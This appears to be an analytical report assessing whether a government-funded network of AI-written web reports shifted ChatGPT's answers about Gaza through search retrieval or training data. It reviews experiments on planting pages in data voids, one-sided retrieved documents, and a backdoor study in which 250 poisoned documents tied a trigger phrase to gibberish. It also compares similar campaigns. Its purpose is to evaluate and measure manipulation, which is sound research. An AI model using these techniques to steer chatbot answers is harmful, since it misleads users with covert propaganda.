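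Excluding one site may not achieve much. Sadeghi describes a NewsGuard audit from May 2025 in which some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, but still repeated Russian disinformation and cited other propaganda sites for it. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells data that helps AI companies identify such sites. Still, other sites can carry the same claims, and Piro already advertises that it builds third-party websites for its clients. It is also unclear what rule OpenAI would apply to Hanover, which discloses its government funding and gets much of its effect from true statements.

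### How often it happened

By mid-August, the search systems behind ChatGPT and Perplexity could find Hanover reports, and both chatbots used them as sources when answering users who had not asked about the institute. The tests do not show what share of relevant answers used the reports.

Politico's and Novara Media's results don't show much about how often ChatGPT cites Hanover. Suppose each outlet asked ChatGPT five comparable questions, a number chosen only for illustration. If ChatGPT cited Hanover in 10% of such answers, Politico would have had a 41% chance of seeing at least one citation and Novara Media a 59% chance of seeing none, so their opposite results would not be surprising. Even at a rate of 3%, Politico would have had about a 14% chance of seeing a citation, and at 30%, Novara Media would still have had about a 17% chance of seeing none.

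The published results probably make citations look more common than they were, because reporters who tested ChatGPT and found no citations of propaganda sites may not have mentioned the test. Novara Media did report its own negative result, but only in a single sentence.

Measuring the rate properly would take hundreds of answers. If the true rate were around 10%, a tester would need about 400 independent answers to estimate it to within three percentage points. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test from the same month, in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. The chatbots did well, and some of the summaries at the top of search results did less well. The test did not cover Hanover.

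Piro may have better figures, since it offers to track how often chatbots cite its clients. Its partner Res advertises such figures. According to NoonPost, Res says that it published about 70 pieces in six weeks for a cybersecurity company and raised the share of test questions that led chatbots to cite the client from 14% to 75%. Res measured this itself, and the subject was a commercial one with far less competition than Gaza. The people behind Hanover also questioned ChatGPT themselves. A Hanover Institute report dated 7 July describes asking it 20 questions about the Rothschild conspiracy theory, which ChatGPT rejected every time. If Piro or Res measured how often ChatGPT cited Hanover, neither has published the result.

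No independent test from September or later seems to exist, although one could have gone unnoticed. The evidence therefore covers about two weeks in August, and ChatGPT's search results for these questions may have changed a good deal since then.

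## Did the citations change the answers?

Nobody has published evidence that a Hanover report changed what ChatGPT says about Gaza. Experiments with other pages suggest that a report could change an answer if it were one of the few pages ChatGPT read. Nobody knows how often that happened.

### What a citation can do to an answer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether Israel is starving Gaza. Without Hanover's report on starvation, it might reply, "UN investigators and human rights groups have concluded that Israel used starvation as a weapon. Israel denies this." That answer is invented, and so are the four in this table, which show how ChatGPT might reply if it also found the report.

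| Effect of the Hanover report | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT cites it, but the answer stays the same | "UN investigators and human rights groups have concluded that Israel used starvation as a weapon. Israel denies this." (The second sentence now links to Hanover.) |
| ChatGPT adds a fact | "UN investigators and human rights groups have concluded that Israel used starvation as a weapon. Israel denies this and says 1.78 million metric tons of food entered Gaza between October 2025 and June 2026." |
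| The framing shifts | "No court has ruled on whether Israel is starving Gaza. Israel reports large deliveries of food, while UN investigators and human rights groups accuse it of using starvation as a weapon." |
| The conclusion changes | "No. Many people in Gaza have gone hungry, but the evidence does not show that Israel is starving them." |

A reporter who only checked for citations would count the first three as the same result, because each could include a link to Hanover. The fourth could include one too, but a reader would probably notice it. Hanover's reports rarely argue for a plain "no", so the effect to look for is a shift in framing.

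The line between adding a fact and shifting the framing isn't sharp. Adding the figure for food deliveries to a two-sentence answer makes it sound more favourable to Israel, even though the rest of the wording is the same. In a long answer with a dozen other figures, it might make no difference.

### Why a link is weak evidence of influence

The pages a chatbot cites aren't always the ones that most affected its answer. In one example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited the right documents. The researchers then removed the ten documents it had retrieved, one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. This is a single question, and some of those changes could be ordinary variation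 between runs.

Other researchers estimate a source's influence by measuring how closely the answer resembles it. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) analysed answers from ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity to 602 prompts. It scored each cited page on how often and how early the answer referred to it, how many of the answer's paragraphs did so, and how much wording the two shared. ChatGPT cited about 7 pages per prompt and Perplexity about 16, but the average score was 0.27 for ChatGPT's pages and only 0.06 for Perplexity's. A Hanover page cited by ChatGPT may therefore influence the answer more than one cited by Perplexity.

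One weakness of that comparison is that a chatbot citing fewer pages will tend to take more from each. An answer can also resemble a page without drawing on it. If Hanover and ChatGPT both describe the same UN report, their wording will overlap even if ChatGPT didn't use Hanover. The same problem affects *CC-GSEO-Bench* (2025), in which a language model judges how many of a page's facts and ideas appear in an answer.

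Zhang and colleagues also found that pages in a question-and-answer format scored slightly lower than other pages (0.095 against 0.101). So Hanover's layout may have helped chatbots find the reports without making them rely on the reports more.

Hanover's server logs wouldn't settle the question either, if anyone released them, because they could prove that ChatGPT fetched a page but not that it used the text. In an experiment described in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), researchers asked chatbots about a web page, updated the page, and asked again. Even after OpenAI's system had fetched the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still out of date.

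### What happens when chatbots read one-sided pages

The best evidence from the real ChatGPT comes from an experiment in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). Guerra, Jobe and colleagues made up 56 obscure claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. They put one web page online for each claim and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about the claims. The planted pages showed up in 31% of the 504 answers.

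ChatGPT linked to a planted page in 50 of its 168 answers, and in 45 of those it repeated what the page said. So when ChatGPT cited a page in a data void, it had nearly always used it. Only 15 of the 45 answers included a warning or expressed doubt. Adding statistics, citations and an early summary to a page made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

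ChatGPT could find almost nothing else about red aircraft, whereas it can find a great deal about hunger in Gaza. One of the 56 pages concerned a heavily covered subject, the Epstein files, and it appeared in 11% of answers. That is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from, particularly as the page's claim was deliberately absurd. Guerra and colleagues say that comparing sparsely covered subjects with well-covered ones would need a separate experiment.

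Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, came closer to Hanover's method, because the pages they planted were accurate but argued only one side. They took 210 questions on 42 disputed topics and had a model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer each from the five most relevant documents in a collection. Another model classed each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers averaged the results. They then added one-sided documents and repeated the process:

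| One-sided documents, as a share of those arguing about the topic | Average score after adding supporting documents | Average score after adding opposing documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 6.4% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| 11.9% | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| 14.4% | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| 18.9% | +0.37 | −0.33 |

The change from +0.04 to +0.37 is equivalent to about a third of the answers moving one step, for example from neutral to supporting. Answers from four models made by other companies also moved towards the side of the added documents, although those from one, Google's Gemma, hardly moved when the documents were opposing.

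These shifts are probably larger than anything Hanover could achieve on a major question about Gaza. At the highest level, the added documents made up about a third of the five that the model read, and it was told to use only those five. ChatGPT, by contrast, can search again and draw on what it learned in training. Hanover's reports would make up a similar share of what ChatGPT reads only if it retrieved several of them at once or read very few other pages.

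The experiment could also miss Hanover's effect because its scores record only which side an answer takes. An answer that stayed neutral but began with the lack of a court verdict would still score 0. Yang and colleagues also tried telling the model that its sources might be unbalanced, but this reduced the score only from +0.37 to +0.26, because an instruction can't supply the missing arguments. Giving the model two documents from each side and one neutral document reduced it to +0.15, and adding the warning to that reduced it to +0.02.

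### What happens when sources conflict

For most questions about Gaza, ChatGPT will find pages that contradict Hanover. Whether it then discounts Hanover depends partly on how it treats different sources, and the experiments on this are not very reassuring.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models two conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and organisations, each attributed to a fictional source. The models generally favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's.

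This matters because Hanover often repeats its claims, stating in 20 reports, for instance, that no court has ruled. If ChatGPT retrieved three of those reports for one question, the repetition might give the point more weight than it deserves. The models' preference for government sources also means that a funding notice with the words "Israeli government" could lead a model to give the page more weight as easily as less. The result may not apply to Hanover, because the agencies in the experiment were bodies like civil registries, with no stake in a war, and Schuster and colleagues used models that anyone can download, not the ones behind ChatGPT.

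In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including several from OpenAI, up to GPT-5. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a real, named news outlet gave a different number, and measured how far its answer moved. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the outlet's reliability made almost no difference. Its popularity mattered about twice as much, but still very little. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false numbers but no better at telling good outlets from bad ones.

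The two experiments seem to conflict on whether a source's identity influences models. Models may respond to the type of source a name suggests much more than to that source's record, which could explain the difference. If so, the name "Hanover Institute for Public Policy" may help the campaign because it sounds like a think tank. This is speculation, since neither experiment included think tanks.

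Models' answers also don't reliably show that their sources disagree. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which researchers placed two contradictory statements in a longer text. With texts of about 1,000 words, the models almost always gave one answer and left out the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discouraged mentioning a conflict, but the models still didn't mention most contradictions when the researchers dropped that instruction. A question about Gaza leaves much more room to describe both sides, so ChatGPT may handle it better than these tests suggest.

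### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

The obvious check is to compare ChatGPT's answers from July and late August, but that is only possible if someone saved the July answers. Even then, a difference could have several causes.

ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, measured this kind of variation in versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral, though not in ChatGPT. He asked them twice a day for 30 days to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. When he gave a chatbot the same prompt twice in a row, its scores for the same action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Someone who compared one ChatGPT answer from July with one from August could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the campaign.

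Companies also change their chatbots without telling users. Mistral's scores became milder and its confidence fell after an update on 27 September. The main change users could see was a renamed option. In the week before Anthropic released a successor to Claude Opus 5, the old model gave far more neutral scores than usual for five days, then went back to normal. Vasilyev found no sign of this change in the interface and doesn't know the cause. A tester who started that week would have seen the model's scores change within days, with no new website to explain it.

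A gradual change could be even more misleading. Vasilyev cites a 36-week study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude hedged more over time on political questions. A successful Hanover campaign would also make ChatGPT hedge more about Gaza, so a rise in phrases like "no court has ruled" between July and August could reflect that general trend rather than the campaign.

A new UN report or court filing can also change an answer for good reasons, and press coverage of Hanover could too. Comparing answers from July with those from late August would therefore combine the effect of Hanover's reports with the effect of their exposure.

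The Whitebox study of ChatGPT's answers about Israel shows how much framing can vary for reasons other than the campaign. According to Ynetnews, the prompts dealt with Gaza, international law, self-defence, occupation and war crimes. In Israel, ChatGPT emphasised security and fighting terrorism. In the United States it gave more attention to law and civilian casualties, in Turkey to regional power, and in Spain to human rights, with Amnesty International and El País among its sources. The answers were otherwise broadly similar, so the differences were mostly in framing rather than conclusions.

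Whitebox sells a service that tracks chatbot answers, so it has a commercial interest in advising Israel to work on the sources chatbots read. Ynetnews doesn't say how many prompts Whitebox used or how often it repeated them, so chance may account for some of the differences. The article attributes them to both location and language but doesn't make clear whether Whitebox translated the prompts. Language alone can affect ChatGPT's answers. The University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts* describes research in which ChatGPT gave higher civilian casualty figures for the Middle East conflict when asked in Arabic than in Hebrew.

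The Whitebox study can't show whether Hanover had any effect, because it compared answers across countries, not answers with and without Hanover. But if its findings are right, a tester who asked from London in July and from New York in August could see a change in framing that had nothing to do with the reports.

### A test that could settle it

A better method is a counterfactual test, which compares answers to the same questions with and without Hanover's website as a source during the same period. The tester would write a large set of neutral questions about Gaza without copying Hanover's headlines, and ask ChatGPT each one many times, keeping the model version, language and location the same. The tester would allow the website in a random half of the runs and block it in the other half. An OpenAI update or a big news story would then affect both halves equally.

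Someone would then remove the links and any mention of Hanover from the answers and pass them to coders who didn't know which half each came from. The coders would follow rules written in advance, such as recording whether an answer mentions the lack of a court verdict before the UN commission's findings. They would work blind because many people have strong views about Israel and this campaign, and a coder who knew Hanover was involved might see its influence where there was none.

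Blocking Hanover means another page will take its place, so the test would measure Hanover's effect compared with that page's. This is the right comparison for this question, but the test would not capture anything a model had learned from the reports in training.

OpenAI could run this test most easily. Ordinary users have no reliable way to block one website in ChatGPT, and asking it to ignore the Hanover Institute would put the name into the prompt. Outsiders could use OpenAI's programming interface, which gives software access to its models. But *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), which covers several versions from ChatGPT 5.2 to 5.5, reports that this interface only partly reproduces the ChatGPT website's searches and sources.

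Another option is to save the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for a question and have a model write the answer twice, once with the Hanover report and once without it. *CITECHOICE* (2026) shows the value of such a controlled comparison. It first found that a search agent cited documents high in the results more often than those in fifth place, by 42.3 percentage points. When the researchers froze each conversation, swapped the order of two documents that supported the same fact, and regenerated only the final answer, the gap fell to 7.9 points, and to zero in a set of cases set aside for checking. Most of the original gap evidently came from better documents ranking higher, not from the ranking itself.

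Either version of the test needs a lot of answers. Suppose that 20% of answers lead with the lack of a verdict when Hanover is blocked, and 25% do when it is allowed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed in each half is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The next bracket measures the random variation in the two halves, and the last bracket is the difference the tester hopes to find. The total is about 2,180 answers. Detecting a difference half as large would take nearly four times as many.

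The formula treats every answer as independent, but answers to the same question will resemble each other. A tester would therefore do better with hundreds of different questions than with ten questions asked 109 times each. To account for this resemblance, Yang and colleagues used each topic, rather than each answer, as the unit when they calculated the uncertainty in their results.

### How large the overall effect might be

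A Hanover report can change an answer only if ChatGPT searches, the search returns the report, and the report then affects the wording. The overall effect is therefore a product of three rates. Nobody has published any of them for Hanover, so the numbers here are purely hypothetical. Suppose ChatGPT searches for 50% of questions about Gaza, retrieves a Hanover report in 2% of those searches, and changes its framing in 25% of the answers where it has one:

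0.50 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0025

That is 0.25% of all answers, or one in 400, if ChatGPT searches for 50% of prompts. The share could well be higher. ChatGPT searched for 98.6% of the prompts in the data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, and using that figure would raise the result to about 0.5%. However, those prompts were for a study of search and may not resemble what people usually ask.

The retrieval rate is the most uncertain of the three and could vary widely between questions. For people whose questions closely match a Hanover headline, it might be 20% instead of 2%, and then 2.5% of their answers would change. A campaign could have a real effect on a few narrow questions and almost none on the questions most people ask, and an average over all questions about Gaza would hide this.

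An effect of 0.25 percentage points would also be nearly impossible to detect from ordinary answers. If the share of answers that open with the lack of a verdict rose from 20% to 20.25%, the test would need about 400,000 answers in each half, by the same formula. It would be far more practical to start with questions for which ChatGPT is known to retrieve a Hanover report, measure how often the report changes the answer, and find the retrieval rate separately, which OpenAI may already have in its search records.

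## Could the reports have entered ChatGPT's training?

The models behind ChatGPT in August 2026 were almost certainly not trained on any Hanover reports, because their training data seems to have ended months earlier. Later models could have some of the reports in their training data, although the dates published so far make that unlikely.

A slant that a model learned in training would be harder to remove than one it picked up from a search. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), points out that a company can block a website from its chatbot's search but can't block what the model has already learned. DFRLab says the only fix is to retrain the whole model. That is probably too strong, since developers can also change a model's answers with further tuning.

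### From a web page to a trained model

CTech, Calcalist's English edition, notes that putting articles online for chatbots to find differs from retraining ChatGPT. Only OpenAI can retrain the model, and a web page has to get through several stages before it is used in training.

For a report to enter the training data, a crawler must collect its page. The EU's AI Act requires developers to describe their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists two sources of web text: OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, and Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly 2 billion pages a month. Either could easily miss a new site that few others link to. Common Crawl's crawler also doesn't run scripts, so it misses text that loads only after a browser runs one. DFRLab found that many pages on Glassbridge, a network of websites run by Chinese public relations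 firms, load their text this way, and Common Crawl had saved those pages empty. Hanover's reports probably don't have this problem, since ChatGPT's search could read them and Res builds its software for machine readers.

OpenAI then filters the pages for quality and safety. It doesn't give its criteria, but such filters mostly target spam, garbled text and harmful material. The Hanover reports are grammatical and full of figures and references, so they would probably pass unless OpenAI also excludes AI-written text or known propaganda sites.

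The next stage is deduplication, in which software deletes copies and near-copies so that the model doesn't learn the same text repeatedly. Most of the 124 reports would probably remain because they answer different questions. But they share a layout, stock phrases and sources, so a strict filter could drop some. Some methods delete repeated passages instead of whole pages. They could remove the funding notice, which is the same on every Hanover page, and leave the claims about Gaza.

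The remaining text is used for training. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hanover's reports total 560,000 words, or roughly 750,000 tokens, so even if every report were included, they would make up less than one in 13 million of the training tokens.

Finally, OpenAI tunes the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. OpenAI says this helps its models follow the company's policies. Tuning strongly influences how a chatbot handles disputed subjects, so it could weaken a slant the model learned from web pages. It might not weaken Hanover's slant, because a sentence like "no court has ruled" sounds careful, and a process that rewards careful answers could even encourage it.

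### The models ChatGPT used in August

OpenAI happened to change ChatGPT's models on 6 August, the day the main run of reports began. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), Plus and Pro users got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and free users got a new default model, evidently GPT-5.6 Luna. Both replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. Most of the reports came out after that day, so the new models can't have learned from them.

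The release date doesn't exclude the few reports dated June and July, but the knowledge cutoff does. The cutoff is the date after which a developer doesn't expect its model to know about events. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, a page for software developers, gives it as 16 February 2026, ten weeks before Piro's first work order for the Israeli account. That date is for the version developers use, and the ChatGPT version and Luna could have later cutoffs. But even with a July cutoff, the training data could include only the few reports that were already online, if their dates are genuine.

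The case is even clearer for GPT-5.5, which ChatGPT used until then. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) dates the model's latest training data to February 2026 and the end of the GPTBot crawl to December 2025.

| Model | Released | Latest date given for its data | Could it contain Hanover reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | February 2026 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 August 2026 (ChatGPT version) | 16 February 2026 (knowledge cutoff, developers' version) | Almost certainly not |
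| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 (knowledge cutoff); 6 August 2026 (newest data) | A few at most |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 18 May 2026 (knowledge cutoff) | Only if OpenAI added newer data |

A company can keep training a model after releasing it. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reviews the disclosures that AI companies made under the EU law, and AIAL's notes on GPT-5.5 criticise OpenAI for not indicating whether it does this. But OpenAI could hardly have trained ChatGPT on the reports in the week or so before Politico's test, so the August citations are evidence only about retrieval.

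### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

GPT-6 Astra is harder to rule out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April, but the training summary says the model's data came from various periods, "with some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". This awkward phrase answers a question about the latest date of collection, so it presumably means that the newest data was collected on 6 August.

That date is also the first day of the main run, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI says GPTBot's collection for this model ended in about May, before any known Hanover report. The newest data may not have been web pages, since OpenAI also trained the model on material from its own staff, contractors and ChatGPT users. The remaining way the reports could have entered training is through Common Crawl. AIAL complains that most companies name Common Crawl without specifying which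 version they used, so outsiders can't work out which pages were in it. If OpenAI used a summer version, GPT-6 Astra's training data could include one of the reports dated June or July, but it is very unlikely to include the rest.

TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 18 May. The reports are later than that, but some of the training data may be too. GPT-6 Astra's newest data came 14 weeks after its stated cutoff, and the same gap would take GPT-6.2's data to 24 August, ten days after the last report. GPT-6.2 may not have the same gap, and any data from those final weeks could again be mostly tuning material. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as being for ChatGPT Work, the Codex programming tool and outside developers, so someone who asks ordinary ChatGPT about Gaza may not be using them.

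OpenAI also updated two other models in October, according to its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Their training data could have included pages from August, but the release date doesn't show whether it did. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out in September with a knowledge cutoff in April.

The reports could also get into training indirectly. OpenAI says it may train on people's ChatGPT conversations, depending on their privacy settings. If ChatGPT repeated a Hanover claim to a user in August, that conversation could end up in the data for a later model without the filters checking the Hanover website. There are probably very few such conversations, and OpenAI could still remove them.

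### Common Crawl and the crawler rules

It is unclear whether Common Crawl holds any Hanover pages, but anyone can check its public index. The Hanover site's robots.txt file, which sets rules for crawlers, would show whether the site allows GPTBot. OpenAI says that GPTBot follows these rules and that the company also takes steps to apply them to pages from public datasets. Hanover's makers had no obvious reason to block GPTBot, since they apparently wanted AI systems to use the reports.

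Common Crawl can take a long time to archive much of a new site. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network has been adding to its English-language site since 2023, but DFRLab found only 37 of the site's articles in the archive in November 2024. A year later there were about 40,000. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl had begun to treat the site as more valuable, and the network's operators helped by giving crawlers a full directory of its pages. Hanover published for nine days and then, as far as anyone has reported, stopped, so Common Crawl may never crawl its site as heavily.

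Finding Hanover in the archive would not prove that a model had learned from it. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with a cutoff of December 2023, by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it continued with the rest. Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. It had also saved nearly 10,000 pages from "Reliable Russian News", part of the Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of that material. Meta's filters may have removed it, or the model may have been trained on it without memorising it.

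The same caution applies to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, which reports that an analysis of chatbot queries and training data shows that Brad Parscale's websites are working.

Failing to find Hanover in Common Crawl wouldn't rule out training on the reports either. GPTBot collects pages separately, and the Justice Department has copies of the reports in Piro's filings. OpenAI lists legal and government sites among the most relevant sources for GPT-6 Astra, so a later crawl could collect the reports from those filings even if it never visited the institute's site.

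### Whether a few documents are enough

People who argue that a small number of documents can corrupt a model usually rely on a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of several sizes, up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by random text to the training data. About 250 of these documents were enough to make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. The larger models did not need more planted documents than the smaller ones, even though they had trained on far more ordinary text.

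This result shows that a tiny share of the training data can have a large effect, so an effect from 124 reports can't be ruled out just because they are few among trillions of tokens. DFRLab summarises the study as showing that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large and capable models. That is much broader than what the researchers tested, and a model with 13 billion parameters is much smaller than the 405-billion-parameter model DFRLab itself used.

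The main difference is that the Hanover reports would compete with far more text than documents planted around a rare trigger phrase. Almost no other text is attached to such a phrase, so the model learns what comes next only from the planted documents. Its answer to a question about Gaza draws on all the training data about the war, including years of news reports, UN documents and arguments from both sides. Even if that data held only 100,000 pages on the war, which is surely too low, all 124 Hanover reports would make up about 0.1% of them, and many of the reports concern antisemitism or older history.

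The planted documents also all trained the model to do one simple thing, which was to produce gibberish after an unfamiliar phrase. Hanover's reports make many different points, and even the one about courts not having ruled appears in only a minority of them. Much of their content is also true and available elsewhere, so a model may already have learned it. To shift ChatGPT's framing, the reports would have to do something different from the planted documents and change how much weight the model gives to facts it has already learned. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, while Hanover's would have to be crawled and pass filtering first.

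The comparison is closer for data voids, such as Hanover's narrower questions about Hamas, where a model would have little other text to learn from. Any effect of training on the reports would be more likely to show up in answers to those questions than in answers about the war as a whole.

DFRLab's experiment is closer to Hanover's situation because it involved real propaganda and a model that a company had trained for general use. But it measured memorization, and a model that can recite RT's article may still describe it as false in its answers to users. DFRLab also predicts that the Pravda pages in Common Crawl "will almost certainly skew" future models, but its tests can't support that prediction because most of those pages are too recent to have been in Llama's training data.

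### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be ChatGPT reproducing wording found only in the Hanover reports with search off. A tester could type the first half of a distinctive sentence from the reports and see whether the model completes it. The test would need a new conversation with ChatGPT's memory feature off, so that the model couldn't draw on text from an earlier search.

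The best sentences to test would be long, odd ones that no journalist has quoted. "A party to the events" is too ordinary a phrase to prove anything. "The reframe is the denominator" is strange enough, but 404 Media quoted it, so a model could have learned it from the news. Numbers from the institute's own calculations could also work, such as its correlation between protest arrests and antisemitic incidents on American campuses, if the tester first checked that no other page had repeated them.

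AI very likely wrote the reports, which also complicates the test. Language models tend to produce similar prose, so ChatGPT might complete a Hanover sentence correctly because it would have written the same thing. Running the same test on GPT-5.5, whose training data ended before the reports existed, would address this. If the newer model did much better than GPT-5.5 on the Hanover sentences but no better on sentences from similar pages that went online after both models' cutoffs, its training data probably included the reports.

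A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because models memorise only a little of their training data, and DFRLab says its completion method can reveal patterns that are hidden in models tuned for conversation, like ChatGPT's. OpenAI could run a much simpler test by searching its training data for the institute's domain and passages from the reports.

Even a perfect match would show only that the model was trained on the Hanover reports. To show that the reports changed its answers about Gaza, researchers would need to compare many answers, with search off, from two versions of the model, one trained with the reports and one without. Training a full-size ChatGPT model twice would be far too expensive for this purpose. Researchers could use a smaller model, or give an existing one some extra training on the reports, but they would need to include a realistic amount of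 other writing about the war, because they could infer very little about ChatGPT from a model that learned about Gaza only from Hanover.

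## What similar campaigns achieved

The closest comparison with Hanover is a group of websites that Brad Parscale's company, Clock Tower X, made for the Israeli government. Those sites started ten months earlier with far more money, and Parscale's contract explicitly mentioned chatbots. Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot have cited them, but no published test seems to have found ChatGPT citing them in an answer about Israel. Researchers who studied a much larger Russian campaign got a similar result. Two of the four chatbots they tested cited its websites, almost always on narrow questions, but ChatGPT never did.

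### The Clock Tower X contract

Parscale's company, Clock Tower X, signed the contract with Havas Media Germany on 8 September 2025, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026). Havas later hired Piro as well. Clock Tower X agreed to use websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is OpenAI's name for its models, but here it probably means chatbots in general. "GPT framing results" has no standard meaning. It could mean getting the sites cited or changing how chatbots describe Israel, and a contractor could get the sites cited without changing those descriptions.

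The $46.5 million is the sum of payments in three stages. NoonPost lists $6 million for the first four months, $9 million from December, and seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October 2026. It describes the December change as an increase from $6 million to $9 million, but the total is right only if the $9 million was paid on top of the $6 million.

Much of this money was for other work. The first agreement also required at least 100 pieces of content a month, 5,000 variations on them and 50 million monthly views, with 80% of the content aimed at Gen Z. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* adds that Clock Tower X was to place its messages with Salem Media Network, where Parscale is an executive. The contract defined success as "sentiment movement" among the people reached, so the company could succeed even if chatbots' answers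 stayed the same.

The Washington Examiner counted 11 websites in March 2026, all with a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of Israel. They include Allyvia, which promotes the American alliance with Israel; Paxpoint, which presents Israel as committed to peace; and Fact Signal, which looks like a fact-checking site. Most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute, so they can't have persuaded many people directly.

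### Tests of the websites

Parscale's team told Axios in April that it was "seeing success" in getting popular AI systems to use the sites, but declined to provide data. On 28 July 2026, Drop Site News, an American investigative outlet, published the most extensive outside tests, by Nick Cleveland-Stout, who reported on Hanover a few weeks later.

| Tester | Date | What the reporters asked | Result |
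|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | March 2026 | Prompts meant to bring up the sites | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not cite them |
| Axios | April 2026 | A search about Israel and Hamas, using wording from one of the sites | ChatGPT did not cite them |
| Drop Site | July 2026 | Whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States | Perplexity answered "Yes", with Allyvia as its top source |
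| Drop Site | July 2026 | Whether technological cooperation with Israel has benefits | Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity used the sites as sources |

The most striking result is Perplexity's "Yes", which was its whole answer according to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), which republished much of the Drop Site article in Portuguese. The chatbot took a side on a political question and relied on a site paid for by one of the countries involved, whereas most of the concern about Hanover is over framing.

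It's not clear that Allyvia changed the answer. The question was about benefits, and Allyvia's purpose is to list them, for example in an article on how supporting Israel helps the American economy and American security. Perplexity's answer might have been yes without Allyvia, because American governments have supported military cooperation with Israel for decades and many official pages explain why. Drop Site would have had to ask the same question with Allyvia blocked to find out.

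The ranking is harder to explain away because American military aid to Israel is widely covered, yet a site less than a year old appeared above newspapers, think tanks and the Pentagon. As with Hanover's report on the "most moral army", a close match between question and page may have been enough.

The table is weak evidence that the campaign failed in spring and succeeded by summer, because the Washington Examiner and Axios tested different chatbots from the ones that gave Drop Site its main results. Gemini is the only chatbot in the table that went from not citing the sites to citing them, and the questions had changed too. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude's results can vary from one moment to the next because it searches through other companies' systems. Anthropic also said that it reviews cases where Claude shows users low-quality sources and tries to make them rarer.

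Parscale's claim of success may therefore be true in a limited sense, since some popular chatbots did use the sites. His technical partner, Scott Stouffer, describes a more modest aim than the "framing results" in the contract. Stouffer founded Market Brew, the search-modelling company that worked on the sites and in which Parscale's firm invests. He told Axios that the aim was to make facts easier to retrieve, and that this was "less about changing the conversation".

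### Which chatbots mentioned the Israeli funding

Drop Site also asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the site's connection to the Israeli government, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. Those two also cited the network most readily, so their users were the most likely to read its claims without learning who had paid for them.

This was a fairly easy test. Answering a question about Paxpoint by name involves finding out what Paxpoint is, and the notice is on every page. A question about Israel doesn't call for that, and the excerpt the chatbot retrieves may leave out the notice. ChatGPT's good result therefore doesn't show that it would mention the funding whenever it used one of the sites. NoonPost also says that disclosure varied from session to session, so repeated tests might not show the same difference between the chatbots.

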